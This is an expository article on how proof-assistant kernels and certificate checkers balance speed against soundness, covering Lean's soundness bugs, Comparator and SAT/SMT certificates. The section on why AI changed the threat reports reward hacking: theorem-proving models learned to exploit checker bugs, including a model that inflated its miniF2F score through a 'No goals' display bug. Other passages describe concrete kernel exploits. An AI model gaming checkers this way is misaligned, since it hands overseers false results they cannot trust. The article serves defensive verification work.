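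The best-known use of reflection is Georges Gonthier's proof of the four-color theorem in Rocq, announced in 2005. The theorem says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Part of the proof shows that none of 633 arrangements of regions can occur in a smallest counterexample. For each arrangement, a program goes through the colorings of the surrounding ring. A ring of 14 regions has 199,291 colorings, even counting those that differ only by swapping colors as one. Gonthier proved the program correct, and Rocq's kernel ran it on all 633 arrangements.

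### Lean's native evaluation

Lean can also use native evaluation, which compiles a function to machine code, runs it, and accepts the result without having the kernel repeat the calculation. Until early 2026, the kernel itself called the compiled code, and every such proof listed the same general axiom about trusting the compiler. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that the tactic now runs the calculation and, if the answer is `true`, adds an axiom that states this one result. Printing a theorem's axioms now shows a separate entry for each calculation.

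| Method | Work for 1,000,003 | What it adds to the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| Unary, rule by rule | About a billion steps | Nothing |
| Binary digits, rule by rule | About 200,000 steps | Nothing |
| Built-in arithmetic | 999 divisions, each a step in the proof | GMP and the code that calls it |
| Reflection with built-in arithmetic | A one-line proof and 999 rounds of a loop | Nothing beyond built-in arithmetic |
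| Reflection on Rocq's virtual machine | The same loop in bytecode | The bytecode translator and interpreter |
| Native evaluation | The same loop in machine code | The compiler, the runtime and all hand-written replacements |

Lean's libraries let a programmer attach fast, hand-written code to a function that has a slower logical definition, without proving that the two agree. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that native evaluation makes every such pair part of the trusted base. External checkers don't have Lean's compiler, so they cannot repeat the calculation and can only report the axiom used in its place. Anyone who wants an independent check therefore has to avoid native evaluation.

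The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September 2026 exploited a mismatch in one of these pairs. The function extracts a piece of a string. For a piece at an extremely large position, the logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. The proof used ordinary evaluation to show that the piece was empty and native evaluation to show that it was not. Lean's kernel worked correctly, and anyone who printed the list of axioms could see the extra one. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

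### Caches

A checker can also save time by caching its results. Suppose an expression contains two copies of a smaller one, each of which contains two copies of a still smaller one, and so on for 30 levels. The file stays small because it can store each level once. A checker with a cache works out the type of each level once, but a checker without one works out the type of every copy separately, including more than a billion copies at the bottom level. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a test built on this pattern.

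Kernels can also save time on comparisons, because they constantly have to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. Sonanoda, an experimental checker, skips part of this work. Suppose it has to compare f(a, h, b) with f(a′, h′, b′), where h and h′ are proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so sonanoda compares a with a′ and b with b′ and ignores the proofs. This is safe only if earlier checks have established that both expressions are well formed. Many optimizations rely on a condition like this, and the kernel becomes unsound if any path through the code fails to guarantee it.

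### The equality cache that Lean replaced

In August 2026 Lean's developers replaced a cache in the official kernel after Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, reported that the cache was unsound. The cache grouped expressions that the kernel had found equal. If the kernel had found A equal to B and B equal to C, all three were in one group, so it could later accept that A equalled C without comparing them.

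With the groups, the kernel's result for A and C depended on which comparisons it had made before. A does equal C in Lean's theory, but the kernel's comparison procedure is incomplete, meaning that it misses some equalities. It could confirm that A equals B and B equals C, and still fail when it compared A with C directly.

Hashes made the answer even less predictable. A hash is a short number that a program calculates from an expression, and different expressions occasionally have the same one. The kernel consulted the groups only if the two expressions it was comparing had the same hash. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows that an attacker could make different expressions share a hash so that a comparison succeeded at one stage of checking a definition and failed at another. The kernel then generated two parts of the definition that did not fit together, which made a false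 statement provable.

The new cache stores only the pairs the kernel has actually compared, so earlier comparisons no longer affect the answer. The old cache was in several releases, including 4.28.0 and 4.33.0. Nobody was likely to trigger the flaw by accident, because that required a carefully constructed input. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits, and nanoda, a separately written checker, rejected both.

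Lean 4's support for nested inductive types has had similar problems. These are data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. Carneiro lists them among the additions made for speed. In July 2026 Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug in the code that handles them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes the bug as having bypassed the type checker.

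Fast code can also turn a smaller mistake into a contradiction. When nanoda read in a definition of the natural numbers, it was supposed to compare the rules in the file with rules it had derived itself. Instead, it compared the file's rules with themselves, so it would accept any rules. If the file's rules were wrong, nanoda applied them to expressions with variables, while its fast built-in arithmetic still gave correct answers for specific numbers. Someone could use this conflict to prove a falsehood. Nanoda's developer has since fixed the bug.

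Some soundness bugs don't come from speed features and could occur in a slow kernel too. For example, the release that replaced the equality cache also fixed a check that returned "no" when it could not determine the answer, instead of rejecting the input.

### How long large proofs take

The Lean Kernel Arena also times checkers on Mathlib. Its *Test "mathlib"* uses an exported file of 5.9 GB and 112.1 million lines. To make results comparable between computers, the arena counts the instructions a checker executes and converts them to time at six billion per second. The official kernel's 33.7 minutes therefore represent about 12 trillion instructions. Running on several processors at once does not reduce a checker's reported time.

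| Checker | Time for Mathlib | Results on 97 invalid and 150 valid inputs |
|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | 63 seconds | No errors |
| rpylean | 96 seconds | Accepted 4 invalid inputs |
| con-ron (verified) | 9.6 minutes | No errors, but declined 9 inputs |
| nanoda | 16.0 minutes | No errors, but declined 2 inputs |
| con-leche (verified) | 17.0 minutes | No errors, but declined 9 inputs |
| Official kernel, version 4.35.0 | 33.7 minutes | No errors |
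| Lean4Lean | 40.3 minutes | Rejected 7 valid inputs |

The three fastest checkers made no errors, so speed and soundness did not conflict in these tests. But many of the invalid inputs record known bugs, and anyone can download them, so a new checker can pass them all and still have a different bug.

Much of the difference in speed comes from better programming. In one performance test that Lean Kernel Arena lists, the official kernel takes 19.4 seconds and nano-lean takes about 0.04 seconds. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, says in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) that nanoda is faster than the official kernel because it only has to check finished proofs, so it can use simpler data structures and memory management.

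In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, making it more than five times the size of Mathlib. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that the agents kept compilation manageable by using a platform that stores statements and proofs in separate files. The platform checks each proof separately, assuming the statements that proof relies on.

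As with the verified checker for Isabelle's proofs, a separate check then has to ensure that theorems do not rely on each other in a circle. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* quotes a message that a Claude agent wrote 25 minutes after the platform had marked the theorem as proved. The agent explained that the result still needed an independent recheck, which meant recompiling everything from source, matching every proof to its statement, looking for unexpected axioms and confirming that no theorem depended on itself. The agent expected a first verdict the next morning, about eleven hours later, and planned to run all the proofs through the kernel again after that.

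Anthropic reports that the finished proof passed both nanoda and comparator, a tool that also confirms the theorem's statement is the intended one. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't rely on native evaluation. If the official kernel takes as long per line to check this proof as it does for Mathlib, it would need about three hours. Most of the eleven hours would then have been spent compiling the source, which includes running the tactics.

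Some proofs are too large to check in any of these ways. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to show that every way of coloring the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue gives the same color to all three numbers in some equation a² + b² = c². The proof took up almost 200 terabytes, about 34,000 times as much as the Mathlib export. Reading it at a gigabyte per second would take more than two days. Another team later checked the result with a program that they had proved correct in Rocq but ran outside it as compiled code. The kernel didn't have to do the calculation, but the OCaml compiler became part of the trusted base.

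### When a slow kernel is the greater risk

A small kernel offers no protection if people bypass it because it is slow. Someone who cannot wait for a billion unary steps may switch to native evaluation, which means trusting an entire compiler. Adding arithmetic to the kernel makes it larger but can reduce how much people have to trust in practice. Appel and colleagues made this kind of tradeoff when they added 55 lines of arithmetic to their checker.

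Mini, a deliberately naive Lean kernel by Joachim Breitner, shows that a simple design can limit what a kernel can check. It declined or failed to finish 66 of the arena's 247 inputs with a known right answer. One of those inputs was Mathlib, so people who need to check Mathlib can't benefit from Mini's simplicity.

For everyday work, though, the kernel's speed matters less than these examples suggest. In slides from 2024, Lean's developers reported that kernel checking took about 4 percent of the time to build Mathlib. Constructing the proofs took most of the rest. A kernel ten times slower would therefore have made the build about 36 percent longer. Speed matters more for proofs by reflection, and for people who recheck finished proofs with several kernels.

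Some speed improvements require no extra trust. In version 4.34.0, Lean's developers rewrote the definitions of "and", "or" and "not" in a form that the kernel evaluates much faster, and kept the old versions for the compiler. Unlike the hand-written replacements, each new definition comes with a proof that it agrees with the old one.

Verification can also make fast code safer to use. Lean now ships with con-ron and con-leche, two kernels that the Lean Language Reference lists as verified. Con-leche checks Mathlib in about half the time the official kernel takes, and con-ron in less than a third.

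## How should a proof from an untrusted author be checked?

Anyone who receives a proof from an untrusted author should write the theorem's statement themselves, isolate the checking from the author's code, and run the finished proof through several independently written kernels. Lean's Comparator tool does the checking once the recipient has written the statement. Most users need much less, because they wrote the proof themselves and only want to catch their own mistakes.

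The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. Honest authors want a valid proof, although their proofs and tactics may contain bugs. Malicious code is written to mislead the user, exploit a bug or compromise the system. The manual classes all unreviewed AI-written proofs and programs as malicious.

### Why AI changed the threat

An AI system can produce a malicious proof in this sense without planning to deceive anyone. Developers often train theorem-proving models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever the checker accepted. If an attempt happens to trigger a bug in the checker, training teaches the model to trigger it again. Rute (2025) warned in *A better Lean checker* that this kind of "reward hacking" would become more common as AI wrote more Lean code.

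The warning followed an incident with a DeepSeek model. Lean's users had believed that a theorem could skip the kernel only if someone wrote special code to make it do so. The model's proof used only ordinary tactics, but a bug kept the theorem from reaching Lean's store of checked results.

A few months later, in September 2025, Andreas Gittis described a clearer case in the Zulip Chat Archive. A model in training had reached 99.83 percent on miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, but all its proofs relied on the same bug. Lean displayed "No goals", which normally means that nothing is left to prove, even though the kernel had rejected the proof and Lean displayed that error too. The model learned to produce the "No goals" message because the training setup rewarded it despite the error.

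In December 2025, Rute wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks to make a proof look believable. But by the following summer, people were using AI to find flaws in Lean's kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a soundness bug that the developers fixed in July 2026.

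### Four levels of checking

Lean's manual describes four checks, each stricter than the one before.

| Check | What it stops | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | An unfinished proof of this theorem; honest bugs in tactics | The imported libraries and all axioms |
| Printed axioms | Unfinished proofs and extra axioms anywhere the theorem depends on them | The authors' honesty, and the command that prints the list |
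| Rechecking the stored files | Theorems that got into Lean's records without passing the kernel | The format of the files, and the meaning of the statement |
| Comparator | A changed statement; hostile code; with several kernels, any bug they do not all share | The recipient's statement, the sandbox and Comparator itself |

The tick marks mean that the kernel has accepted a proof based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. They appear even if an imported library contains an unfinished proof. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Trail of Bits found while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, also had tick marks.

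The second check is a command that prints the axioms a theorem relies on. For a sound result, the list should contain at most Lean's three standard axioms. If the proof is unfinished, the list includes an axiom called `sorryAx`. But a Lean file can run any code its author likes, including code that changes what this command prints.

The third check uses a program called lean4checker, which reads the compiled files and runs every proof in them through the kernel again. It does not check whether the promised theorem is in the files, so, as Rute pointed out, it would not have been enough in the DeepSeek case.

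Rute also gave a two-line example that passes all three checks. The first line makes Lean read "+" between whole numbers as multiplication. The second states that 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 × 0 is 0. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, and the theorem uses no suspicious axioms, but Lean still displays the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0". To catch this, a checker needs a separate copy of the statement that the proof's author could not change.

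### How Comparator works

In May 2025, Rute proposed an official tool that would compare an untrusted proof with a trusted statement, much as Metamath Zero separates its specification file from its proof file. Two unofficial tools already did something similar. Lean's developers then built Comparator to judge AI-written proofs in the AIMO series of mathematics competitions.

The recipient writes a "challenge", a Lean file that states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. The author submits a "solution", which states the same theorem and proves it. Lean's *Comparator* describes what happens next:

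1. Comparator compiles the challenge inside a sandbox, a restricted environment. Code running there can read the computer's files but can write almost nowhere except the project's build directory.
2. A separate program exports the compiled challenge to a simple file format. This also runs in a sandbox, which no longer allows writing to the build directory.
3. Comparator compiles and exports the solution in the same way.
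4. It compares the two versions of the theorem, together with every definition that the statement uses directly or indirectly.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms the recipient has permitted.
6. It runs the exported solution through the kernel.

Rute's example fails at the fourth step. The challenge uses "+" for addition and the solution uses it for multiplication, so the two statements differ even though they look the same.

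The export steps prevent a different attack. Lean normally loads compiled files straight into memory without validating them, so an author could craft a file that corrupts the program reading it. Comparator works from the exported text instead. None of the author's code is still running when Comparator runs the kernel.

A positive result means that the theorem matches the challenge, uses only permitted axioms and has a proof the kernel accepts. Lean's developers list six assumptions behind this guarantee:

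- The challenge, everything it imports and the project's build settings are trustworthy.
- The recipient has not already compiled the solution or any other hostile file, which could have altered the challenge.
- The recipient has installed the sandbox and export programs.
- The sandbox works, and the solution does not exploit a bug to escape from it.
- The kernel is correct, or at least one of them is if the recipient uses two.
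- The recipient is not running Comparator from an account with special privileges.

The manual adds that Lean's logic must be sound and Comparator's code must be correct. Challenges that leave a definition for the author to fill in need separate review, because authors can game them.

The command that Lean's developers recommend works around a known sandbox vulnerability that they expect Linux 7.1 to fix. A recipient can avoid relying on the sandbox by compiling the solution on another computer and copying over only the results.

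These precautions are inconvenient. After trying Comparator in December 2025, Rute complained in the Zulip Chat Archive that the sandbox needed Linux and the Go programming language, which nothing else in Lean required. Rute also thought the rule against compiling the solution beforehand guarded against hacks too sophisticated for AI at the time. Comparator has since become a command in Lake, Lean's standard build tool.

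Nanoda's author, Chris Bailey, had objected to the original proposal. Rechecking a theorem and everything it depends on makes sense for a famous result, but Bailey considered it too slow for training an AI, which may attempt millions of proofs. Faster kernels have since reduced this problem but not eliminated it. However, a model trained with a weaker check may learn to exploit a bug in it and keep producing invalid proofs afterward.

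### What a second kernel adds

Carneiro recalls that Lean's developers advertised its several external checkers from the beginning as one reason Lean would avoid the soundness bugs that had troubled Rocq. But Comparator did not use them at first. The Lean 4.29 edition of The Lean Language Reference describes a version that ran only the official kernel. The current version has a `--paranoid` option that runs several kernels, and the current manual recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious. Lean now ships with five kernels, including nanoda and Lean4Lean.

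A second kernel can reject false proofs that the first accepts. Suppose each of two kernels would wrongly accept one false proof in a thousand. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept a given false proof is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Errors that the kernels share change this result. Suppose a tenth of each kernel's errors come from a cause that affects both, and the rest are independent. The chance that both accept a false proof is then

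0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.00010081,

which is about 100 times higher. A third kernel with the same shared errors would reduce only the second term, so the total would stay just above 0.0001. Once a few kernels are in use, it is more valuable to remove what they share than to add another. Engineers call such shared errors common-mode failures.

Common-mode failures can come from copied code or from software that the kernels share. Lean4Lean's treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, and both Lean4Lean and con-leche depend on the same runtime as the official kernel.

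Programmers who share no code can still make the same mistake, because some parts of the logic are easy to get wrong. In the Lean Kernel Arena's results for late November 2026, six of the 36 entries accept the same invalid proof. Two pairs of them appear from their names to be versions of the same project, which leaves four projects. One entry from each wrongly accepts 2, 2, 3 and 5 of the 97 invalid inputs. If those errors fell at random, the chance that any input would fool all four is about

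97 × (2 × 2 × 3 × 5) / 97⁴ ≈ 1 in 15,000.

This exaggerates how surprising the coincidence is, because the case was picked from a long list of results for being striking. Even so, treating the kernels as independent would be a mistake.

Multiplying probabilities also describes accidents better than attacks. An attacker who has found a bug in one kernel can then look for one in the next, so a second kernel may only double the work. But both kernels must accept the same proof, which makes the attack harder because a proof built around a bug in one kernel usually contains a step that the other rejects.

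### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 two kernels did accept the same invalid proof. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published the AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture mentioned earlier, and both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false" and reported the bug. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

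The proof relied on two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the official kernel's bug was unusual because a proof that exploited it could exploit a bug in another checker at the same time. Comparator also accepted the proof, since its guarantee held only if at least one of the two kernels was correct.

Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to the official kernel, suggested that both bugs were discovered in the same month because AI models had become good enough to find them.

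Jonathan Brossard, a security researcher, took a pessimistic view in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), a public security advisory. Brossard points out that the disproof had passed an independent checker, so rechecking was not enough to protect against this flaw. He treats kernel bugs as a software security problem, since a false proof could enter a project through any library it imports. He recommends rechecking existing proofs with the repaired kernel wherever security depends on them. He also notes that Lean had no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

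Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, agreed that the danger was real. Brossard quotes him as writing, "This is going to keep happening." But de Moura concluded in the postmortem that checking with an independent kernel still works as long as users keep both kernels up to date, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs. He also had a longer-term argument for having many kernels, which had appeared in Lean's slides that June. When two kernels reach different results on a proof, at least one has a fault that its developers might not have found alone.

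Brossard is right about the version of nanoda that accepted the proof, and de Moura is right about the version that was current when the bug became known. Many people will be running a kernel more than a week old. A proof that has already passed therefore needs to be checked again after each soundness fix, which requires someone to have kept the source or the exported proof.

The bugs that Lean's developers fixed in the following weeks are better evidence than a single episode. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Three of them could not make Comparator accept an invalid proof, even with only the official kernel, because they required hostile code running alongside the kernel or stopped working once the proof was exported. The other two could make it accept one, unless the user also ran an external checker such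 as nanoda.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) adds the three flaws described in earlier sections. The table compares them with the Collatz bug.

| Bug in the official kernel or its runtime | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| The Collatz bug | Did not have it, but had a different bug until a week earlier | Affected |
| The equality cache | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
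| A check that returned "no" when it could not decide | Accepted the same false proof | Believed unaffected |
| The memory fault in Lean's runtime | Unaffected | Uses the same runtime |

Neither external kernel was enough by itself, since nanoda missed the third bug and Lean4Lean missed the first. An up-to-date nanoda and Lean4Lean together would probably have stopped the known exploits for all four bugs, but they might not stop an attacker who had studied all three kernels.

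## How can a proof assistant use a solver it does not trust?

A proof assistant can safely use an untrusted solver if it checks every answer before accepting it. People who connect a proof assistant to an outside program can treat the program's answers in three ways:

- **Believe them.** The proof assistant adds each answer as an axiom, and the outside program joins the trusted base.
- **Replay them.** The proof assistant uses the answer as a guide to a proof that goes through its own kernel.
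- **Check them with a verified program.** The outside program supplies a certificate, and a checker that someone has proved correct examines it.

### A skeptical link between HOL and Maple

Believing a solver's answers is risky. Harrison's 1994 slides, *Theorem Provers and Computer Algebra Systems*, show the computer algebra system Maple giving 0 for the integral of √(x²) from −1 to 1. The function is never negative, and the correct value is 1. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk show Maple returning two different values for another integral, 0.41 from its exact formula and 1.97 from a numerical calculation.

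John Harrison and Laurent Théry connected Maple to the proof assistant HOL but had HOL check everything Maple returned. They describe this method in *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple* (1998) as separating the search for a solution from the check.

One of Harrison's examples is the integral of sin³u from 0 to t. Maple's answer is

−⅓ sin²t cos t − ⅔ cos t + ⅔.

Differentiating is easier than integrating, so HOL differentiates this answer, which should give sin³t. It gets −⅓(2 sin t cos²t − sin³t) + ⅔ sin t, and neither program could simplify that to sin³t. Harrison therefore wrote x for sin t and y for cos t, subtracted x³, and had Maple factorize the difference:

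−⅓(2xy² − x³) + ⅔x − x³ = −⅔x(x² + y² − 1).

HOL checks the factorization by multiplying out. Both sides come to −⅔x³ − ⅔xy² + ⅔x. Since sin²t + cos²t = 1, the bracket on the right is zero, so the derivative is sin³t and Maple's integral was correct. If Maple had returned a wrong factorization, the two sides would have differed and the proof would have failed.

Harrison also mentions the compromise of accepting the answer but tagging the theorem as dependent on Maple. Lean's use of a separate axiom for each native calculation is similar. Other projects simply trusted the answers. *A bi-directional extensible interface between Lean and Mathematica* (2021) mentions a link that let Isabelle users rewrite formulas with equations taken from Maple.

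Skeptical checking needs an answer that contains something to check. If Maple reports only that a number is prime, HOL has nothing to multiply out. Caprotti and Oostdijk, in *Formal and efficient primality proofs by use of Computer Algebra oracles*, solve this with a theorem that Henry Pocklington published in 1914. In a simplified form, n is prime if there are a prime q ≥ √n that divides n − 1 and a number a such that:

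- aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n;
- a^((n−1)/q) − 1 has no factor in common with n except 1.

For n = 1,000,003, the outside program can supply q = 166,667 and a = 2. Then (n − 1)/q is 6, and 2⁶ − 1 is 63, whose only prime factors, 3 and 7, do not divide n. Confirming the remainder of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰² modulo n takes about 20 squarings, while trial division would take 999 divisions. The proof assistant must also confirm that 166,667 is prime, which it can do by the same method. Caprotti and Oostdijk used this approach in Rocq to prove that a 44-digit number is prime, for which trial division would take more than 10²¹ steps.

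### A two-step proof that no solution exists

A SAT solver looks for true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which is true when at least one of several statements holds. If it finds such values, they are the certificate, and anyone can check them by substituting them into the clauses. If no such values exist, the solver needs another way to show that, because listing every combination for 100 variables would take 2¹⁰⁰ lines.

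Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four clauses. In the standard file format, 1 stands for x, 2 for y, a minus sign for "not", and 0 for the end of a list:

```
clause 1:  x or y             1  2 0
clause 2:  x or not y         1 -2 0
clause 3:  not x or y        -1  2 0
clause 4:  not x or not y    -1 -2 0
```

The same proof in the two most common formats is:

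```
DRAT       LRAT
1 0        5 1 0 1 2 0
0          6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line of the LRAT proof adds clause 5, which requires x to be true, with the hint "1 2". The checker assumes that x is false and looks up clause 1, which forces y to be true. It then looks up clause 2, where both alternatives are false. This is a contradiction, so x must be true.

The second line adds clause 6, which is empty, with the hint "5 3 4". An empty clause has no alternatives, so nothing can satisfy it. Clause 5 makes x true, and clause 3 then makes y true, which makes clause 4 false. The checker has now confirmed that the four original clauses have no solution.

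The DRAT proof contains the same new clauses without hints, so the checker has to find the clauses that lead to a contradiction. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) explains that confirming one added clause can involve thousands of forced values. After each one, a DRAT checker must find which clauses have only one possible alternative left. Specialized data structures reduce this work but make the checker more complicated. An LRAT checker only follows the listed hints. If the first hint were "1 3", the checker would find that clause 3 was already true once y was true, so it would reject the step.

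Both formats also allow RAT steps, which give the formats their names. These steps add clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones but cannot remove the last solution. For instance, a proof may add the clause "z" if z is a new variable, because any solution can be extended by making z true. More generally, a proof may add a clause C containing z if, for every existing clause D containing "not z", combining C with the rest of D gives a clause that passes the same contradiction test. An LRAT proof lists every such D with its own hints.

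Solvers can write DRAT easily, but producing hints during the search would slow them down, so a separate program, drat-trim, usually converts DRAT to LRAT. Nobody has to trust drat-trim or the solver. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues point out that drat-trim might turn an incorrect proof into a correct one, and the result would still be valid.

The LRAT checker itself must be correct. Philipp found that a widely used one, lrat-check, accepted an empty clause even when its hints led to no contradiction. It therefore approved an invalid proof that "x or y" and "not x or y" have no common solution, although making y true satisfies both.

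### cake_lpr

In *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023) used HOL4 to prove that if the machine code of the checker cake_lpr prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", the input file contains a formula with no solution. They compiled cake_lpr with the verified CakeML compiler, so the compiler is not in the trusted base. The trusted base still includes HOL4 and the formal models of the processor and of the system calls that read files and print results. The theorem does not guarantee that the program will have enough memory to finish.

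Tan and colleagues tested cake_lpr on 102 unsatisfiable problems from a 2019 solver competition. Drat-trim converted 97 of the proofs within 5,000 seconds each, and cake_lpr accepted all 97. An older verified checker, extracted from Rocq, finished only 36. On a proof with 9.5 million steps, cake_lpr took 44 seconds and the unverified lrat-check took 9. According to CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking*, the annual SAT competitions now use cake_lpr to audit solvers' results.

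Users can also split a very large proof among several runs. For one case of the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about sequences of +1 and −1, using 128 threads cut the checking time from 65 minutes to one. The correctness theorem covers the combined runs. To catch setup mistakes, cake_lpr checks that the runs used the same files and together covered the whole proof.

The length of a certificate depends on the steps its format allows. Cake_lpr accepts an extension of LRAT, called LPR, whose steps can change several variables at once to repair a solution. An LPR proof that four pigeons cannot fit into three holes, one to a hole, takes 12 lines. Converting it to RAT steps with earlier techniques produces 264 lines. Some solvers reason with sums of true/false variables. *PBLean* (2026) provides certificates for this reasoning that Lean can check. Proofs that use these sums to establish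 the pigeonhole principle grow polynomially with the number of pigeons, while proofs limited to the simplest rule for combining clauses grow exponentially.

### Why SMT answers are harder to certify

An SMT solver combines a SAT solver with procedures for particular theories, such as arithmetic or equality. Suppose the input says that a = b, that p(a) is true and that p(b) is false. The SAT solver treats these as three unrelated statements, so it finds no contradiction. The equality procedure then adds a theory lemma, which is a clause that holds in every case because of what the symbols mean:

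not (a = b), or not p(a), or p(b).

The four clauses together have no solution. But an LRAT checker would reject the lemma, because the original clauses don't imply it without the meaning of "=". So the certificate must also show how p(a) = p(b) follows from a = b. Each theory needs its own kind of evidence. For linear arithmetic, this evidence can be a list of multipliers, called a Farkas certificate.

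The certificate must also justify steps that involve quantifiers, the phrases "for all" and "there exists". If the input includes the assumption that f(n) > n for all n, the solver might need only the case n = 7, and the certificate has to record that choice. If the input includes the assumption that some object exists, the solver introduces a name for it, and the checker must confirm that the name is new.

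Solvers also simplify their input before they start searching. If the certificate begins after this preprocessing, it proves only that the simplified problem has no solution. A mistake that turned x ≤ 3 into x < 3 could remove the only solution, and the certificate would still pass.

All this makes the certificate language much larger. The proof format of cvc5, a leading SMT solver, has more than 662 rules (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025, *Lean-SMT*). A checker for the full format has to handle every rule, and each one could introduce a mistake.

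### Sledgehammer and the replay of Z3's proofs

Sledgehammer, a tool in Isabelle, can avoid most of this difficulty by ignoring the details of the outside proof. It selects library lemmas that may help with the user's goal, translates them along with the goal, and sends them to several outside provers. If one succeeds, Sledgehammer passes the lemmas that prover used, with the original goal, to metis, a smaller prover inside Isabelle. Metis then searches for a new proof and sends every step through the kernel.

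Finding a proof from five relevant lemmas is much easier than finding one from hundreds, so metis often succeeds where it would have failed without help. Sledgehammer adds nothing to the trusted base. However, metis must search for a proof again, and this search can fail even though the outside prover found a valid proof, especially if that proof relied on arithmetic that metis lacks.

Sledgehammer can then replay an SMT solver's proof instead. Fontaine, Marion and colleagues, in *Expressiveness + Automation + Soundness*, had already connected Isabelle to a solver for equality without quantifiers. In 2010 Sascha Böhme and Tjark Weber did the same for Z3, a much more powerful solver, in both Isabelle and HOL4. For each rule in Z3's proofs, they wrote code that derives the same conclusion through the kernel. Z3's proofs omit many details, particularly about how it simplifies formulas, so the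 code had to work them out again. Even so, the replay was sometimes faster than Z3's original search, and it leaves the trusted base unchanged.

### SMTCoq and lean-smt

SMTCoq, a plugin for Rocq, runs a verified checker on the solver's certificate instead of replaying each proof step. It includes a proof that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the original goal is true. Rocq's kernel runs the checker by reflection, which relies on the kernel's fast evaluation features. Those features are therefore part of the trusted base, but the solver is not.

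Mohamed and colleagues chose replay for lean-smt, which connects Lean to cvc5, because Lean's kernel is slower than Rocq's at running large programs and because any change to cvc5's proof format would have required a new correctness proof for the checker. With replay, they only need to change the code for the affected rule.

Lean-smt supports about 200 of cvc5's rules, enough for the most common goals, and reconstructs them in three ways:

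- For 163 rules, it applies a Lean theorem that states the same rule.
- For 37 rules, it runs a tactic that combines several theorems. One such rule adds up any number of inequalities, so the tactic has to choose the right theorem for each mixture of <, ≤ and =.
- For 5 rules that involve calculation, such as rearranging polynomials, it runs a verified procedure by reflection.

If lean-smt cannot reconstruct a step, it leaves the step for the user to prove. Lean's kernel checks the complete proof, so neither cvc5 nor the reconstruction code is part of the trusted base.

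The kernel also catches errors in translating the goal for cvc5. SMT solvers assume that every type has at least one member, but Lean allows empty types. The statement "if every x has property p, then some x has it" is valid for the solver but false in Lean when the type of x is empty. If a proof relies on this assumption, lean-smt must prove that the type has a member, or the reconstruction fails.

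On a standard set of goals for evaluating Sledgehammer, lean-smt performed about as well as Sledgehammer's own SMT connection. It checked SMT proofs about as fast as SMTCoq and covered more kinds of problems. It was slower than unverified checkers, but generally by less than a factor of ten.

### bv_decide

Lean's `bv_decide` tactic proves statements about fixed-width binary numbers, such as the claim that adding any 64-bit number to itself is the same as shifting its digits one place to the left. Testing all 2⁶⁴ numbers is impractical, so the tactic takes these steps:

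1. It assumes that the statement is false and simplifies the result.
2. A verified procedure replaces each 64-bit number with 64 true/false variables, and each operation with a circuit of "and" and "not" gates. This is called bit-blasting.
3. The tactic turns the circuit into clauses and runs the SAT solver CaDiCaL on them.
4. If CaDiCaL finds a solution, the tactic shows the user a counterexample. Otherwise CaDiCaL writes an LRAT proof.
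5. A checker with a soundness proof in Lean checks the LRAT proof.

The solver and its proof remain outside the trusted base, but the LRAT checker runs by native evaluation. According to Lean's documentation, this adds an axiom and puts the Lean compiler in the trusted base. A Comparator user who permits only the three standard axioms would therefore reject the resulting Lean proof.

In return, users get a tool that can handle large problems. In *Interactive Bitvector Reasoning using Verified Bit-Blasting*, Böving, Bhat and colleagues (2025) report that `bv_decide` solved more problems from the standard SMT collection than CoqQFBV, previously the best verified tool of this kind. They also used it to verify more than 7,000 statements from the LLVM compiler. If one of these statements were false, the compiler could change what a program does.

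### A valid proof of the wrong problem

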